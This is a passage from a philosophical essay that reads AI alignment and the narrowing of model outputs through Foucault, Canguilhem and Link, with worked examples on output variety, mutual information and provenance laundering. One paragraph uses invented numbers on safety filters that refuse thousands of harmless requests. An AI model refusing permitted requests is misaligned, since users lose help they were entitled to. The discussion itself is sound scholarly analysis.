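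Preference training therefore passes the first three tests when we apply them to answers, but so does a factory that measures its bolts and scraps the bad ones. An institution that uses a model to score people can pass all five, even if those people write in very different ways.

### Is managed variety still normalization?

In his 1978 lectures, Foucault described a form of power that keeps rates within an acceptable range and doesn't require everyone to match one standard. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment Backfire*, argues that alignment works this way, by setting a range of acceptable behaviour and managing how a model's outputs vary within it. If this is right, a company could restore a lot of variety to its model's outputs and still be exercising normalizing power.

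Some decisions that developers face fit this description. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 of the million requests a model receives each day are dangerous. A strict filter that stops 99% of the dangerous requests but refuses 5% of the harmless ones would let 20 dangerous requests through and refuse 49,900 harmless ones. A looser filter that stops 90% of the dangerous requests and refuses 0.5% of the harmless ones would let 200 dangerous requests through and refuse 4,990 harmless ones. A company that compares these totals and settles on an acceptable rate reasons much as Foucault's government does about theft.

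The reward model fits less well. It scores each answer against a learned standard, so it is more like an examiner than a table of death rates. Fukui's own example, an instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", describes an ideal rather than a rate. Alignment looks more like a mixture of security and discipline, which Foucault also found in most institutions.

Fukui tested groups of ten AI agents and varied how many had instructions to behave in an aligned way. Adding more such agents lowered an index of harmful group behaviour in English but raised it in Japanese. In another experiment, Fukui instructed agents to act as individuals, but group conformity stayed above 84%, so asking for individuality may not produce it. However, the experiments varied prompt instructions, not preference training, and their results would fit a disciplinary reading of alignment equally well.

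Link's flexible normalism helps with a different case, in which someone widens the range of what counts as normal but keeps measuring people. Suppose a company's writing assistant offers several national styles of business email instead of only an American one. If the company then scores each employee's emails by how closely they match one of the approved styles, more employees will count as normal, but the company is still measuring all of them. If nobody scores the emails, the company has added variety without normalizing anyone, even though the effective number of styles could be the same in both cases.

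Rios-Sialer's remedy would let users, evaluators and affected communities specify which differences between outputs matter, and would then measure how a model's output varies along those lines. This could help groups that current models rarely represent. But someone would still have to decide whose list to use, and anything missing from the list could disappear without affecting the score.

### Is a narrowed model less normal?

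Canguilhem judged health by what an organism can do when its circumstances change. By that standard, one repetitive answer doesn't show that a model is unhealthy. A researcher would have to change the situation and see whether the model's answers change appropriately.

Suppose one model gives a single, suitable answer in each of 20 equally common situations, and the answer is different every time. A second model chooses at random among the same ten answers whatever the situation. For any one prompt, the first model has an effective number of answers of 1 and the second has 10. But only the first model's answers depend on the circumstances. Mutual information measures this dependence:

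I = H(all answers) − average H(answers within one situation)

This is ln 20 − 0, or about 3.0, for the first model and ln 10 − ln 10, or zero, for the second. The usual measures of variety would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order for Canguilhem's purposes.

Actual models seem to have some of this hidden flexibility. Reworded prompts and verbalized sampling bring out variety that direct requests don't, so part of the apparent loss is limited to one kind of request.

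A severe loss of variety could still make a model harder to adapt, as Canguilhem's argument about species that lose their rare forms suggests. Reinforcement learning can reward a rare strategy only if the model tries it. Suppose new conditions make an unusual strategy the best one. If the model uses it 5% of the time, the chance that it appears at least once in 16 attempts is 56%. If narrowing has reduced its probability to 0.2%, the chance is only 3%. Developers could supply examples of the strategy, but they would first have to know what it was.

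The analogy with living beings fails in two ways. Canguilhem thought that values begin when an organism is not indifferent to its own condition. As far as anyone knows, a model that can only compare time to a river is no worse off for it, and it does nothing to recover the other metaphors. If the narrowing hurts anyone, it hurts the model's users and developers.

Adapting to a prompt is also different from normativity in Canguilhem's sense. A model that writes like a poet on request is following a norm the user supplied, whereas an organism establishes norms through the way it lives. Developers set a model's norms from outside. In this respect, a model is closer to Canguilhem's account of society, where some people set norms for others, than to his example of the lizard in its habitat.

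His idea of health therefore applies better to people who use models. An employee who writes fluent reports with an assistant but can no longer write one without it would resemble the man who keeps a steady pulse by avoiding stairs. Researchers would need to take the assistant away, or give people a task it handles badly, to detect such a loss. There is no good evidence of this loss so far.

### Useful narrowing, human clichés and an ugly history

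Some narrowing is clearly desirable. A model that stops giving wrong answers to arithmetic questions has less varied output but loses nothing useful. Foucault's concept allows for this, since schools normalize spelling and most people value being able to spell.

People may also benefit from conforming. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite research on consumer complaints to a US federal agency, which found that language model use was somewhat more common in areas with lower levels of education. They suggest that models can help people who lack formal language to write in a way that institutions take seriously. Each person may get a better hearing, but as more people use the formal style, it becomes more standard, and complaints written without it may become easier to dismiss.

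This objection works against anyone who treats every loss of variety as a harm, but it doesn't answer Kouros, who is concerned with how a standard gets its authority. Anyone can check a sum without consulting the raters, but there is no such check for a letter of condolence, so it matters more who judged the examples and whether anyone else can challenge their judgment.

Another objection is that people repeat themselves too. When people choose a number from 1 to 10, they pick 7 far more than a tenth of the time. Repetition is also necessary for language. In *LLM, Inc*, Hull (2024) discusses what he calls the "implicit normativity" of models trained with RLHF and draws on the philosopher Jacques Derrida's argument that a piece of language must be repeatable in other contexts to be language at all. Someone who never reused a word or phrase would be impossible to understand, so repetition alone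 can't be what is wrong with a model.

The number of independent sources can still matter. Suppose 1,000 people each have one favourite metaphor for time, with their choices split evenly among ten metaphors. Each person's effective number of answers is 1, but the group's is 10. If they all instead take their metaphor from a model that always answers "river", the group's effective number falls to 1. Real people's favourites are less evenly spread, though nobody has measured by how much, so the actual loss would be smaller.

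Liapis and Panagopoulos point to a further difference, which they call "provenance laundering". Once someone adopts a model's phrase, others judge it as that person's own words and may never learn that thousands of speakers got it from the same source. People pick up phrases from newspapers in much the same way, but a newspaper has a name and often a known point of view, so readers are more likely to recognize where its phrases come from.

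The history of the word "normal" can't show that its present uses are harmful. Galton helped invent correlation as well as eugenics, and researchers now use correlation to check measures of variety. His politics don't make those calculations wrong. Similarly, Quetelet's mistake about the average man is not evidence that a language model harms anyone.

History is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence about preference training. Quetelet treated the centre of a distribution as the true value, and raters may similarly treat common answers as better ones. Zhang and colleagues tested for a typicality bias of this kind and could have found none. Their estimate is uncertain, but it is evidence about preference training.

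Even a use of AI that meets all five of Foucault's tests might not be harmful. *A minimum of domination* (Freyenhagen, 2026) quotes a January 1984 interview in which Foucault said he did not believe a society could exist without relations of power. He thought people should look for rules and practices that keep domination to a minimum. A critic therefore has to show that people are worse off under a particular standard, or that they have no reasonable way to challenge or avoid it. A job applicant whom twenty firms reject because of one model's score has a strong case on both counts. A reader who is tired of river metaphors has a weaker case, because they can ask for a different one.
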